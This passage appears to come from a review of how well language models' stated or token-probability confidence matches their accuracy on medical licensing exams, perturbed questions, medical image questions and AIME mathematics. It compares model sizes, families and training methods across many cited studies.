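Confident errors can also be common when calibration looks good. On the Chinese nurse licensing exam in *Performance of the Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.0 Pro got 205 of 237 questions right, or 86%, and gave 30 of its 32 wrong answers a confidence of 8 or more out of 10. Those 30 confident errors made up 13% of its answers, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. If Gemini's confidence had averaged 8.6, the gap between its confidence and accuracy would have been about zero, even with the same 30 errors. A hospital that wants to know the rate of confident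 errors has to choose a confidence threshold and count the wrong answers at or above it.

### Larger and smaller models of the same family

Open-weight families offer a better test of size, because their developers publish parameter counts. Bentegeac and colleagues gave 2,522 MedQA questions to nine models in 2024. One prompt asked for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and they also recorded the token probability of the letter.

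Calibration improved greatly from the weakest model to the strongest. ACE was above 0.40 for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and got 56.5% of the questions right. It was above 0.30 for GPT-3.5, between about 0.20 and 0.25 for Phi-3-Medium and Llama 3.1 8B, and below 0.10 for GPT-4o, which got 89% right.

Size appears less beneficial when measured by AUROC. In the table, the three OpenAI models are successive releases of undisclosed size, and the other rows are pairs of models from the same family.

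| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Phi-3-Medium (14B) | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Most of these values have a margin of error of about 0.02. Llama 3.1's stated confidence therefore showed no clear gain from a ninefold increase in size, and Gemma 2's may have become slightly worse. Phi-3's improved, but only from chance level to 0.57. The values for token probability rose in all three families, but the gain was large for Llama, modest for Phi-3 and within the margin of error for Gemma.

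Bentegeac and colleagues found the thresholds for token probability and stated confidence that best separated right answers from wrong ones. When the token probability of Llama 3.1 70B was above its threshold, the answer was right 96% of the time, and only 10% of the model's errors were above it. For the 8B model, the figures were 78% and 29%. Stated confidence worked much worse at both sizes, with 72% of the larger model's errors and 63% of the smaller model's above the threshold.

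Token probabilities from small models also lost much of their signal on licensing questions from mainland China, where AUROC fell to 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini. Bentegeac and colleagues attribute the small models' weaker accuracy on this set to a shortage of Chinese text in their training data, which could also explain the weaker signal. Miscalibration at this size also occurs in Arabic and English. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) found ECEs of 0.24 to 0.49 for two 7B models.

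A larger survey of models from the same period gives a similar result for stated confidence. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 models in 2024 on the 300 questions of an American self-assessment exam for gastroenterologists. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The exam is behind a paywall, so the models are less likely to have seen the questions in training. Human test-takers averaged about 75%.

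| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence (0–10) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 8.67 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 8.51 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64% | 8.47 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45% | 8.33 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 50% | 8.52 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 54% | 8.88 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51% | 8.48 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70% | 8.54 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
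| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 8.75 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 8.86 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

From Llama 3.1 8B to 405B, accuracy rose by 21 points, mean confidence fell by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and expected calibration error (ECE) halved. Nearly all of the improvement in calibration therefore came from better answers, as Naderi and colleagues also suspect. They also found that in the three best-calibrated and three worst-calibrated models, accuracy fell as the questions got harder for human test-takers, but confidence stayed about level.

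No model in the survey had an AUROC above 0.63. With 300 questions, a difference of 0.03 between two models could easily be due to chance. But the changes from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B (up by about 0.03) and from Gemma 2 9B to 27B (down by about 0.03) are close to what Bentegeac and colleagues measured on different questions. Together, the two studies make it more likely that size had little effect on AUROC in these families.

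The absolute accuracies deserve some caution because 138 of the 300 questions came with images, and the models received only the text. The researchers also capped the length of replies, which cut off some reasoning models before they stated their confidence.

A larger model can be both more confident and better calibrated. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested two 2025 models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the Spanish residency exams with reasoning mode off, and measured confidence from the token probabilities of the answer options. On exams from before the models' release, the 14B model's mean confidence was 6 points higher than the 8B model's. Its accuracy was 14 points higher, so its ECE was lower (0.221 compared with 0.297).

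The January 2026 exam took place after both models were released, so they could not have memorized it. ECE was 0.261 for the 8B model and 0.186 for the 14B model. Both models were slightly more accurate than on the older exams, and their mean confidence was almost unchanged. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain the larger model's advantage, though the new exam had only 194 scored questions and may have been easier.

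### A prompt that divides 100% among the options

Some of the larger models were not overconfident in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,965 questions from licensing exams in five specialties. The prompt asked for a confidence in each of the four options, adding up to 100%, so any confidence a model gave to another option reduced its confidence in its answer. The table shows eight of the 12 models, with the gap calculated from the published means.

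| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | −4.3 | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | −10.8 | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | +18.1 | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | +27.4 | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | −6.1 | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.4% | 80.0% | +31.6 | 79.7% | 80.3% |
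| Qwen2 72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | −0.1 | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | +29.5 | 74.4% | 76.4% |

The small Llama and Qwen models were about 30 points too confident, while Llama 3 70B was somewhat underconfident and Qwen2 72B had almost no gap. On these medical questions, stated confidence was lower for the larger models than for the small ones, by 18 points for Qwen and 23 for Llama.

This effect seems to depend heavily on the prompt. When Naderi and colleagues asked for a single score from 0 to 10, Llama 3 8B averaged 8.5 and Llama 3 70B averaged 8.4. The questions were different too, but they seem unlikely to have lowered the larger model's confidence by 27 points and the smaller one's by only 5. The larger model may have followed the instruction to divide its confidence, while the smaller one still gave most of it to a single option.

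Omar and colleagues report a correlation of −0.40 (P=.001) between a model's accuracy and its mean confidence in its right answers, meaning that weaker models tended to be more confident. The correlation across the 12 averages in their table is about the same, −0.43, but with only 12 points it could easily be due to chance (P of about 0.17). The published P value is consistent with a calculation over 60 combinations of model and specialty, which are not independent. The finding is better read as a tendency in this set of models, with clear exceptions such as GPT-4, which was the fourth most accurate model and among the most confident.

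Confidence was a poor guide to errors even in the models with small gaps. Qwen2 72B was almost perfectly calibrated on average, yet its confidence was only 2 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Omar and colleagues report that GPT-4o had the largest such difference, at 5.4 points, although their table implies 5.9 for Llama 3 70B. They found no consistent relation between this difference and model size. In both families, though, the larger model was slightly more confident when right than when wrong, while the reverse was true of the smaller model.

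The effective sample is also smaller than 1,965, because the set consists of 655 original questions and two GPT-4 rephrasings of each.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Evidence on GPT-5, from August 2025, is mixed. Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o*, entered 120 questions from a Polish specialist exam in gastroenterology into ChatGPT that month, and turned on the reasoning mode for GPT-5. Both models gave a mean confidence of 9.4 out of 10. GPT-4o got 85.0% right and GPT-5 got 86.7%, so the gaps were about 9 and 7 points. (The exam board later withdrew two questions as unclear, and both count as errors here.)

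Jaworski and colleagues publish every answer with its confidence, and the AUROC calculated from these data is 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for GPT-5. This apparent improvement is based on only 18 errors by GPT-4o and 16 by GPT-5. GPT-5 still gave 10 of its 16 wrong answers a confidence of 9 or 10.

Neurology questions did not show the same improvement. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (2026) reports correlations between confidence and correctness of −0.09 for GPT-5, −0.08 for GPT-4o and −0.07 for Gemini 2.5, none distinguishable from zero. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* (2026), a regression used stated confidence and question order to predict which answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right, and it identified at most 1.9% of the wrong answers. The paper still describes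 the confidence scores as a reliable guide to the models' certainty, because higher confidence was associated with a higher chance of being right. With enough questions, an association can be statistically significant but too weak to identify errors.

Stated confidence did much better in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a controlled experiment that tested a model on constructed diagnostic cases instead of exam questions. The model's accuracy was 93.5%, its mean confidence was 78.4% and its AUROC was 0.88, so it was underconfident by about 15 percentage points and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well. The researchers designed the cases to test how confidence responds to evidence, which may make doubtful cases easier to recognize than they are on an exam. In a comparison of several GPT models, the newer or stronger ones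 were not necessarily better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) is one of two studies that include small open models from 2026. The models answered 1,000 MedMCQA questions in their own words, without the multiple-choice options. GPT-4.1, from 2025, got up to 45% right, while Ministral-3-3B, from December 2025, and Gemma 4 E4B, from 2026, got about 20%. Confidence was estimated with nine methods, including P(True). With each model's best method, AUROC was 0.67 for GPT-4.1, 0.69 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.70 for Gemma 4 E4B, and 0.74 for both Ministral-3-3B and GPT-OSS-120B.

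Choosing the best of nine methods on the same questions used to score them inflates every model's score. For four of the five models, the best method on MedMCQA was also the plain probability of the answer text rather than a self-evaluation. Comparing the models on P(True) alone is fairer, and it also shows no advantage for larger models. Its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.67 for every model except GPT-OSS-120B, which was at chance. But the models come from different families, and Kapikiran and colleagues measured only how well confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. A small model could rank its answers as well as a large one and still be far more overconfident.

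The other study, *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026), tested 29 open models with up to 14.8 billion parameters on 38,279 licensing questions in traditional Chinese medicine. Accuracy rose with size in every family, but family mattered more than size. Qwen2-1.5B, from a Chinese developer, got 61% right, while Google's Gemma 3 12B got 40%. The researchers think the main reason for the differences between families is the amount of Chinese text in the training data.

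Huang and colleagues measured confidence as the difference in log-probability between a model's top two options. This margin was 9.5 higher on right answers than on wrong ones for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 3.1 higher for Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model with similar accuracy (75% against 78%). They conclude that calibration does not follow from accuracy, but this comparison is weak evidence because Qwen3.5-9B's margins cover a much narrower range. Multiplying all of a model's margins by three would triple the difference between right and wrong answers without changing how the answers rank by confidence. Huang and colleagues also warn that margins from different models are not comparable. AUROC would have avoided the problem because it depends only on the ranking.

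Calibration figures for newer commercial models come from tasks other than exam questions. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for Gemini Pro 3 on images of oral blistering diseases.

### Differences between specialties

An average over all of medicine can hide subjects in which a model is much less reliable. When Boie and colleagues averaged ECE over their six models, it ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Accuracy was also highest for skin diseases and lowest for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident.

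Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology may be well represented in training data and have clearer right answers, while preventive medicine depends more on context. They did not control for the difficulty or style of the questions, so these explanations are untested. Accuracy could explain part of the difference between the two specialties, because a model that makes few errors has little room to be overconfident.

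Chance also widens the range. With 100 questions per specialty and an average accuracy of 90.4%, chance alone would give Gemini 2.5's accuracy a standard deviation of about 2.9 points between specialties. The actual figure was 3.3. For GPT-4o, chance would produce 3.5 points and the actual figure was 6.5, so it probably had real strengths and weaknesses. The highest and lowest scores among the 20 specialties are the most likely to be partly due to chance, and a new sample of questions would probably show a smaller gap between those two specialties.

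Results on other exams suggest that small models fall further behind in some specialties than in others. On the Spanish residency exams, Qwen3-8B got 49% of the orthopedics questions right, while the three larger models that Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested got 80% to 85%. In pediatrics, it got 54% and the larger models got 76% to 78%. Radiology and nuclear medicine was the hardest specialty for three of the four models. However, some specialties had as few as 10 questions, and these figures measure only accuracy.

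Agreement between answers is also less trustworthy in some specialties. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined 529 MedQA questions on which all the answers agreed. The shared answer was wrong on 11% of questions in pediatrics, 14% in cardiology and 17% in hematology. These differences amount to only a few questions, but the error rate in emergency medicine was about twice the average. A single confidence threshold kept errors below the 15% target in every specialty with enough questions, except emergency medicine.

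Broad subject areas may show more stable patterns than single specialties. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 33 frontier models on MMLU. Across the group, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied professional knowledge and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. The profiles of individual models were too noisy to interpret. Within medicine, Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference between basic science and clinical questions in how well token probability identified errors.

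## Medical questions with missing answers, misleading details or images

Most medical exam questions list the right answer among the options, describe a plausible patient and contain only text. Researchers have changed each of these features to test whether a model's confidence still matches its accuracy.

### Missing answers

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 random MedMCQA questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". In the stomach question from MedQA, the same change would replace the option about a proliferation of mucus-producing cells. The other three options are still wrong, so a model should choose the new one. The researchers asked five models for an answer and a confidence, and counted a wrong answer with a confidence above 0.8 as an unsafe confident error.

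In a separate test, they kept the original options and added a warning to the question. The mildest warning said some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest said the information might not be enough for a fully certain diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. The arrows show the change from no warning to the strongest warning.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence gap | ECE | Unsafe confident errors |
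|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | −0.019 → −0.038 | 0.040 → 0.048 | 3.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 0.125 → 0.091 | 0.119 → 0.079 | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.195 → 0.178 | 0.193 → 0.176 | 24.8% → 16.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 0.158 → 0.145 | 0.171 → 0.148 | 22.2% → 21.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 0.489 → 0.475 | 0.489 → 0.473 | 49.8% → 49.2% |

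The paper's abstract says that accuracy degrades as uncertainty increases, but these results show no such decline. Tahermazandarani and colleagues interpret the nearly unchanged confidence as a failure to take in the warnings. This seems too harsh. The warnings removed nothing from the questions and the models answered about as well as before, so a calibrated model had little reason to become less confident. The warnings even helped somewhat, because unsafe confident errors fell by more than a quarter for GPT-4o and by about a third for GPT-4o mini. (Some of the ECEs are slightly smaller than the corresponding gap, which is impossible if both come from the same answers, so small differences in the table are unreliable.)

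Removing the correct option had a much larger effect:

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean confidence | Confidence gap | ECE | Unsafe confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.691 | 0.499 | 0.600 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.863 | 0.481 | 0.486 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 0.871 | 0.503 | 0.491 | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 0.970 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 82.8% |
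| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 0.998 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on the original questions, and Boie and colleagues found it among the best-calibrated models on unaltered MedMCQA questions. This good calibration did not carry over to questions without the correct option, on which GPT-5 was 50 points too confident.

But GPT-5's confidence did respond to the change. It fell by 12 points, compared with 5 for GPT-4o and 3 for GPT-4o mini, while the confidence of the two small open models rose. Only 23% of GPT-5's wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. A hospital that sent every answer at or below 0.8 to a doctor would have caught most of GPT-5's errors, although GPT-5 chose the "insufficient information" option only half as often as GPT-4o. (The Llama figures deserve less trust, because the paper also gives that model a total rate of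 wrong answers of 79.8%, which is lower than its rate of unsafe confident errors.)

The wording of the new option, "Insufficient information," may have contributed to the low scores. It poorly describes the stomach question, where a model that recognizes the disease has all the information it needs but the right answer is not on the list.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) used a more accurate option, "None of the other answers is correct", and told the models that the answer might not be listed. Four models from 2026 answered 92% to 96% of 100 original MedQA questions correctly. When the correct option was removed, Claude Opus 4.8 chose a wrong answer on 18% of the questions, GPT-5.5 on 12%, Grok 4.3 on 11% and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 6%. On 200 MedMCQA questions, the rates were between 25% and 41%. All these rates are much lower than the 62% to 84% in the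 earlier experiment, but the models, the option and the instructions all differed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better models. Afrasyab calls the wrong choices "inappropriate-confident" but did not ask the models how confident they were, so the experiment measures how often they fail to reject the listed options, not how well calibrated they are.

### Questions that no one can answer

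MetaMedQA is a set of 1,373 medical questions, some of which have no correct option and others of which cannot be answered. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues used it in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (2025) to show that models were poor at recognizing the limits of their knowledge, adjusting their confidence and noticing when a question lacked necessary information. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and GPT-5.5, a newer and stronger one.

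| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognized | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognized | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 was better on every measure, including AUROC, which barely changed with size in the Llama and Gemma families on ordinary exams. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, though, because GPT-5.5 is also from a later generation.

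GPT-5.5 failed to recognize a third of the missing answers and almost half of the unanswerable questions, even though its ECE of 0.062 would be good on an ordinary exam. The ECE covers the whole set, and more than half of the set must be ordinary questions, because GPT-5.5 made errors on 15% of all questions but on at least 32% of each altered kind. Good calibration on the ordinary questions can therefore hide serious overconfidence on the altered ones. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* also reports that GPT-5.5's mean confidence was still high on its wrong answers.

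Real patients don't offer a list of options, so Afrasyab also tested free conversation by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health dialogues. A good reply would ask for the missing details or qualify its advice. Models from the other three companies judged each model's replies. They found unjustifiably definite answers in 8% of replies from Claude Opus 4.8, 21% from Grok 4.3, 30% from GPT-5.5 and 33% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash had been the best of the four at rejecting the MedQA options, and Claude Opus 4.8 had been the worst. Multiple-choice tests with missing answers may therefore be poor predictors of how a model responds to an incomplete history.

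The conversation figures depend heavily on who judges. When GPT-5.5 judged its own answers, it rated 14% as overly definite, less than half the rate the other judges found. In a sample of 50 replies, two independent clinicians rated 52% and 70% as suitably cautious, while the four model judges rated 66% to 84% that way. The deletions were also imperfect, since 14 of the 33 different prompts in that sample could still be answered afterward.

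### Misleading details

A question can also contain all the necessary information and still mislead a model. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes a lethargic 40-year-old with "Nobrain syndrome", an invented condition in which the brain is missing. The patient takes warfarin and aspirin, which make bleeding more likely. GPT-4o's answer was to give plasma and vitamin K to counteract the warfarin, because of a suspected hemorrhage inside the skull. A person without a brain cannot have a brain hemorrhage, and the correct choice was to obtain more history.

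The researchers wrote 100 questions of this kind. Each contains a familiar cue, such as a blood thinner, and a detail that rules out the usual response. Psychologists call the mistake of giving that response anyway the Einstellung effect, a fixation on a familiar method where it no longer works. The questions require only basic medical knowledge, and 53 of them include an option to seek more information. In one question, a boy was born without a left arm and has lost part of his right arm. OpenAI's o1 recommended rechecking his blood pressure on his forehead and falsely claimed that special cuffs exist for this purpose.

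Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models from 2024 and early 2025 were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50%, and o1 with 48%.

To measure sample agreement, the researchers ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days between runs. They compared agreement with accuracy using Brier scores and reliability diagrams. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* plots the scores, so the differences are hard to state exactly. As a guide, a model that gave the same answer in all 15 runs and was right on half the questions would have a Brier score of 0.50, while one with 50% confidence on every question would have 0.25.

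Larger models generally had better Brier scores and were less overconfident than smaller ones such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but even the best were too confident. Accuracy also tended to rise with size, except in Llama 3.1, whose 405B model did worse than its 70B model. The researchers suggest that compressing the larger model may have caused this. The larger models' better Brier scores may partly reflect higher accuracy rather than more cautious confidence.

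The method may also have exaggerated the overconfidence. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so little except the patient's age could make the answers vary. The age differed by only a few days, which gives a model little reason to change its answer, so the high agreement is partly a result of the settings. This matters less for the comparison with ordinary questions. On 254 clinical questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the same models had much better accuracy and Brier scores.

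In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) gave the same 100 questions to newer models. Claude 4.1 Opus got 75% right. The scores of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' scores. The newer reasoning models were also generally better calibrated, although overconfidence persisted, mainly in smaller models.

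This is good evidence that the strongest models now avoid the traps that the models of 2024 fell into. It is weaker evidence of flexible reasoning in general, because the questions had been public since early 2025 and the newer models may have seen them in training. The models also still got some questions consistently wrong. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude 4.1 Opus answered 11 correctly in at least 11 of 15 runs, and five incorrectly in at least 11 of 15 runs. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were nine and eight.

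### Questions about images

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. A typical question about a scan is "Which organ is abnormal, heart or lung?" In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open vision-language models on 2,012 questions about 799 medical images, mostly radiology. Of the questions, 670 were yes/no and the rest were open-ended. The researchers measured confidence by how much a model's 20 answers to each question agreed.

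| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | ECE | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.298 | 0.316 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.605 | 0.943 | 0.338 | 0.340 | 0.338 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.651 | 0.954 | 0.304 | 0.307 | 0.303 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.554 | 0.774 | 0.220 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.618 | 0.811 | 0.192 | 0.204 | 0.202 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.218 | 0.231 | 0.237 |
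| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.434 | 0.640 | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.226 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 0.472 | 0.751 | 0.279 | 0.285 | 0.293 |

Every model was at least 19 points too confident, and the gap was larger on open-ended questions than on yes/no ones. Neither asking the models to reason first nor warning them of a penalty for overconfidence helped consistently.

Model size made no consistent difference to ACE. From 2B to 7B or 8B, ACE fell by an average of 0.002, a negligible improvement. From 7B or 8B to 30B and above, it rose by 0.022. Across both steps, ACE improved in 8 of 15 comparisons within families and worsened in 7.

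The 15 comparisons are not independent, because they come from five pairs of models, each compared on three groupings of the questions. The average rise of 0.022 in ACE depends on one family. On all questions together, the step to the largest model changed ACE by −0.035 for Qwen3-VL, +0.035 for InternVL3 and +0.067 for LLaVA-NeXT, so the average change would be zero without LLaVA-NeXT. InternVL3-38B was also less accurate than the 8B model, which makes that pair a case of a larger model performing worse. The evidence supports concluding that size did not reliably help, but not that it does harm.

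A model can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. From 2B to 32B, Qwen3-VL's accuracy and mean confidence both rose by about 9 points, so the gap between them stayed at about 30 points. LLaVA-NeXT's confidence rose by 11 points and its accuracy by only 4. By contrast, between the text models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, accuracy on the Spanish residency exams rose more than confidence.

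### Adding a check for hallucination

Byun and colleagues first corrected the confidence scores with Platt scaling, which converts each score into a probability using an S-shaped curve fitted to questions with known answers. For stated confidence on open-ended questions, this reduced the average ACE of the 7B and 8B models from 0.418 to 0.100. But Platt scaling cannot improve AUROC, because it preserves the order of the scores.

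Changing the order requires information beyond the confidence score. Vision-language models sometimes hallucinate, which here means giving an answer that sounds plausible but has no basis in the image. Byun and colleagues detected this with an existing method called VASE, which samples ten answers about the original image and ten about a slightly altered version that would look the same to a doctor. It then contrasts the two sets and computes an entropy from the result. High entropy suggests that the answer does not depend on the image.

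Their hallucination-aware calibration combines the confidence *c* and the hallucination score *h*:

$$s = \sigma(a c + b h + d), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

A program fits *a*, *b* and *d* on questions with known answers. In all 160 fits, greater confidence never lowered the corrected confidence, and a higher hallucination score never raised it. With the invented values *a* = 3, *b* = −2 and *d* = −1, an answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a hallucination score of 1.2 gets a corrected confidence of 0.37. An answer with a confidence of 0.80 and a hallucination score of 0.2 gets 0.73, so it now ranks higher even though its original confidence was lower.

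A second version multiplies the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the hallucination score rises:

$$s = c\,\sigma(-\alpha h + \beta)$$

It can therefore only lower confidence. The two versions performed similarly.

Averaged over all eight models, the correction raised AUROC by 5.3 points, and by 7.3 points on open-ended questions. The largest gains were for stated confidence on open-ended questions:

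| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.710 | 0.771 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.614 | 0.742 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.603 | 0.703 |

ACE fell by about as much as with Platt scaling alone, so the better ranking did not worsen calibration. Results were inconsistent on yes/no questions because the hallucination score was only weakly related to whether an answer was right. Replacing it with the difference between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" worked better on these questions, raising the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-8B by 0.150.

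The correction needs few labeled questions, and its results leveled off after about 100 to 200. Most of the added computation comes from generating 20 extra answers per question, which can run in parallel. The correction can still miss confident errors, because a model that looks at the right part of a scan but misreads it the same way each time can get a low hallucination score.

### What the image results mean for text models

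These results clearly contradict the claim that larger models are always better calibrated, but they are weak evidence about models that answer from text alone. An image adds a source of error, because a model can have the relevant medical knowledge but miss the abnormality. It may then give an answer that its language training makes likely, and may repeat that answer in all 20 samples. Text models seem to have less of this problem. With semantic entropy, the text models that Testoni and Calixto tested had ECEs of at most 0.12, compared with 0.20 to 0.34 for the vision models. This comparison is only approximate, because the questions and the method of converting agreement into confidence differed.

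The image study also covers only general-purpose models of up to 38B parameters. Within a family, increasing size raised accuracy by at most 9 points, whereas Llama 3.1 gained 21 points on the gastroenterology exam and halved its ECE. A family of text models whose accuracy barely improves with size could well fail to become better calibrated too, like Qwen3-VL.

The hallucination score cannot be used on text alone because it requires altering an image. However, a text model's confidence can also be combined with a second signal that helps predict errors.

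## Competition problems, proofs and open conjectures in mathematics

Mathematics problems are useful for studying confidence because blind guesses are almost never right and the problems range from school exercises to unsolved conjectures. A model's overconfidence depends largely on how hard the problems are for it. On competition problems, training models to reason at length has reduced calibration error much more than making them larger has, mainly because this training makes them more accurate.

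### Size and reasoning training on the AIME

Zeng and colleagues tested eight models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The models reasoned step by step and then gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 are ordinary instruction-tuned models. Two others are distilled, meaning they learned from the output of a stronger model. DeepSeek made them by training Qwen2.5 base models on 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 were long chains of reasoning from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1. The other three, DeepSeek-R1, DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-32B, were trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-32B started from the distilled models.

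| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction tuning | 11.3% | 0.760 | 0.670 | 87% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.847 | 81% |
| DeepCoder-14B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 57.7% | 0.222 | 0.873 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction tuning | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 90% |
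| Skywork-32B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction tuning | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 82% |

The last column gives each model's highest possible mean confidence, because the gap between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed ECE. If a model was overconfident at every confidence level, this figure is its actual mean confidence.

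More than doubling the size of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, from 14B to 32B parameters, made it slightly less accurate and lowered its ECE by only 0.008. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, did better than both models, but its ECE was still 0.570. It comes from a different developer, so size is not the only difference.

Changing the training had a much larger effect. Distillation reduced ECE by 0.42 at 14B and by 0.51 at 32B. DeepSeek-R1's ECE was 0.43 lower than that of the same-sized DeepSeek-V3, although Zeng and colleagues note that R1 is not a direct continuation of V3.

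Most of this improvement came from higher accuracy. At 14B, the two stages of reasoning training raised accuracy from 11% to 58%, while the highest possible mean confidence fell only from 87% to 80%. Size had a similar effect on the distilled models. Going from 14B to 32B raised accuracy by 19 points and, if both models were overconfident throughout, mean confidence by about 9, so ECE fell. AUROC fell slightly.

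Skywork-32B is an exception. It was 14 points less accurate than the distilled model it started from, but its ECE was lower because its mean confidence was at most 70%. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones much better. This looks like a real improvement in the model's confidence estimates, but the drop in accuracy is odd after further training in mathematics. Zeng and colleagues say only that accuracy gains depend somewhat on the task.

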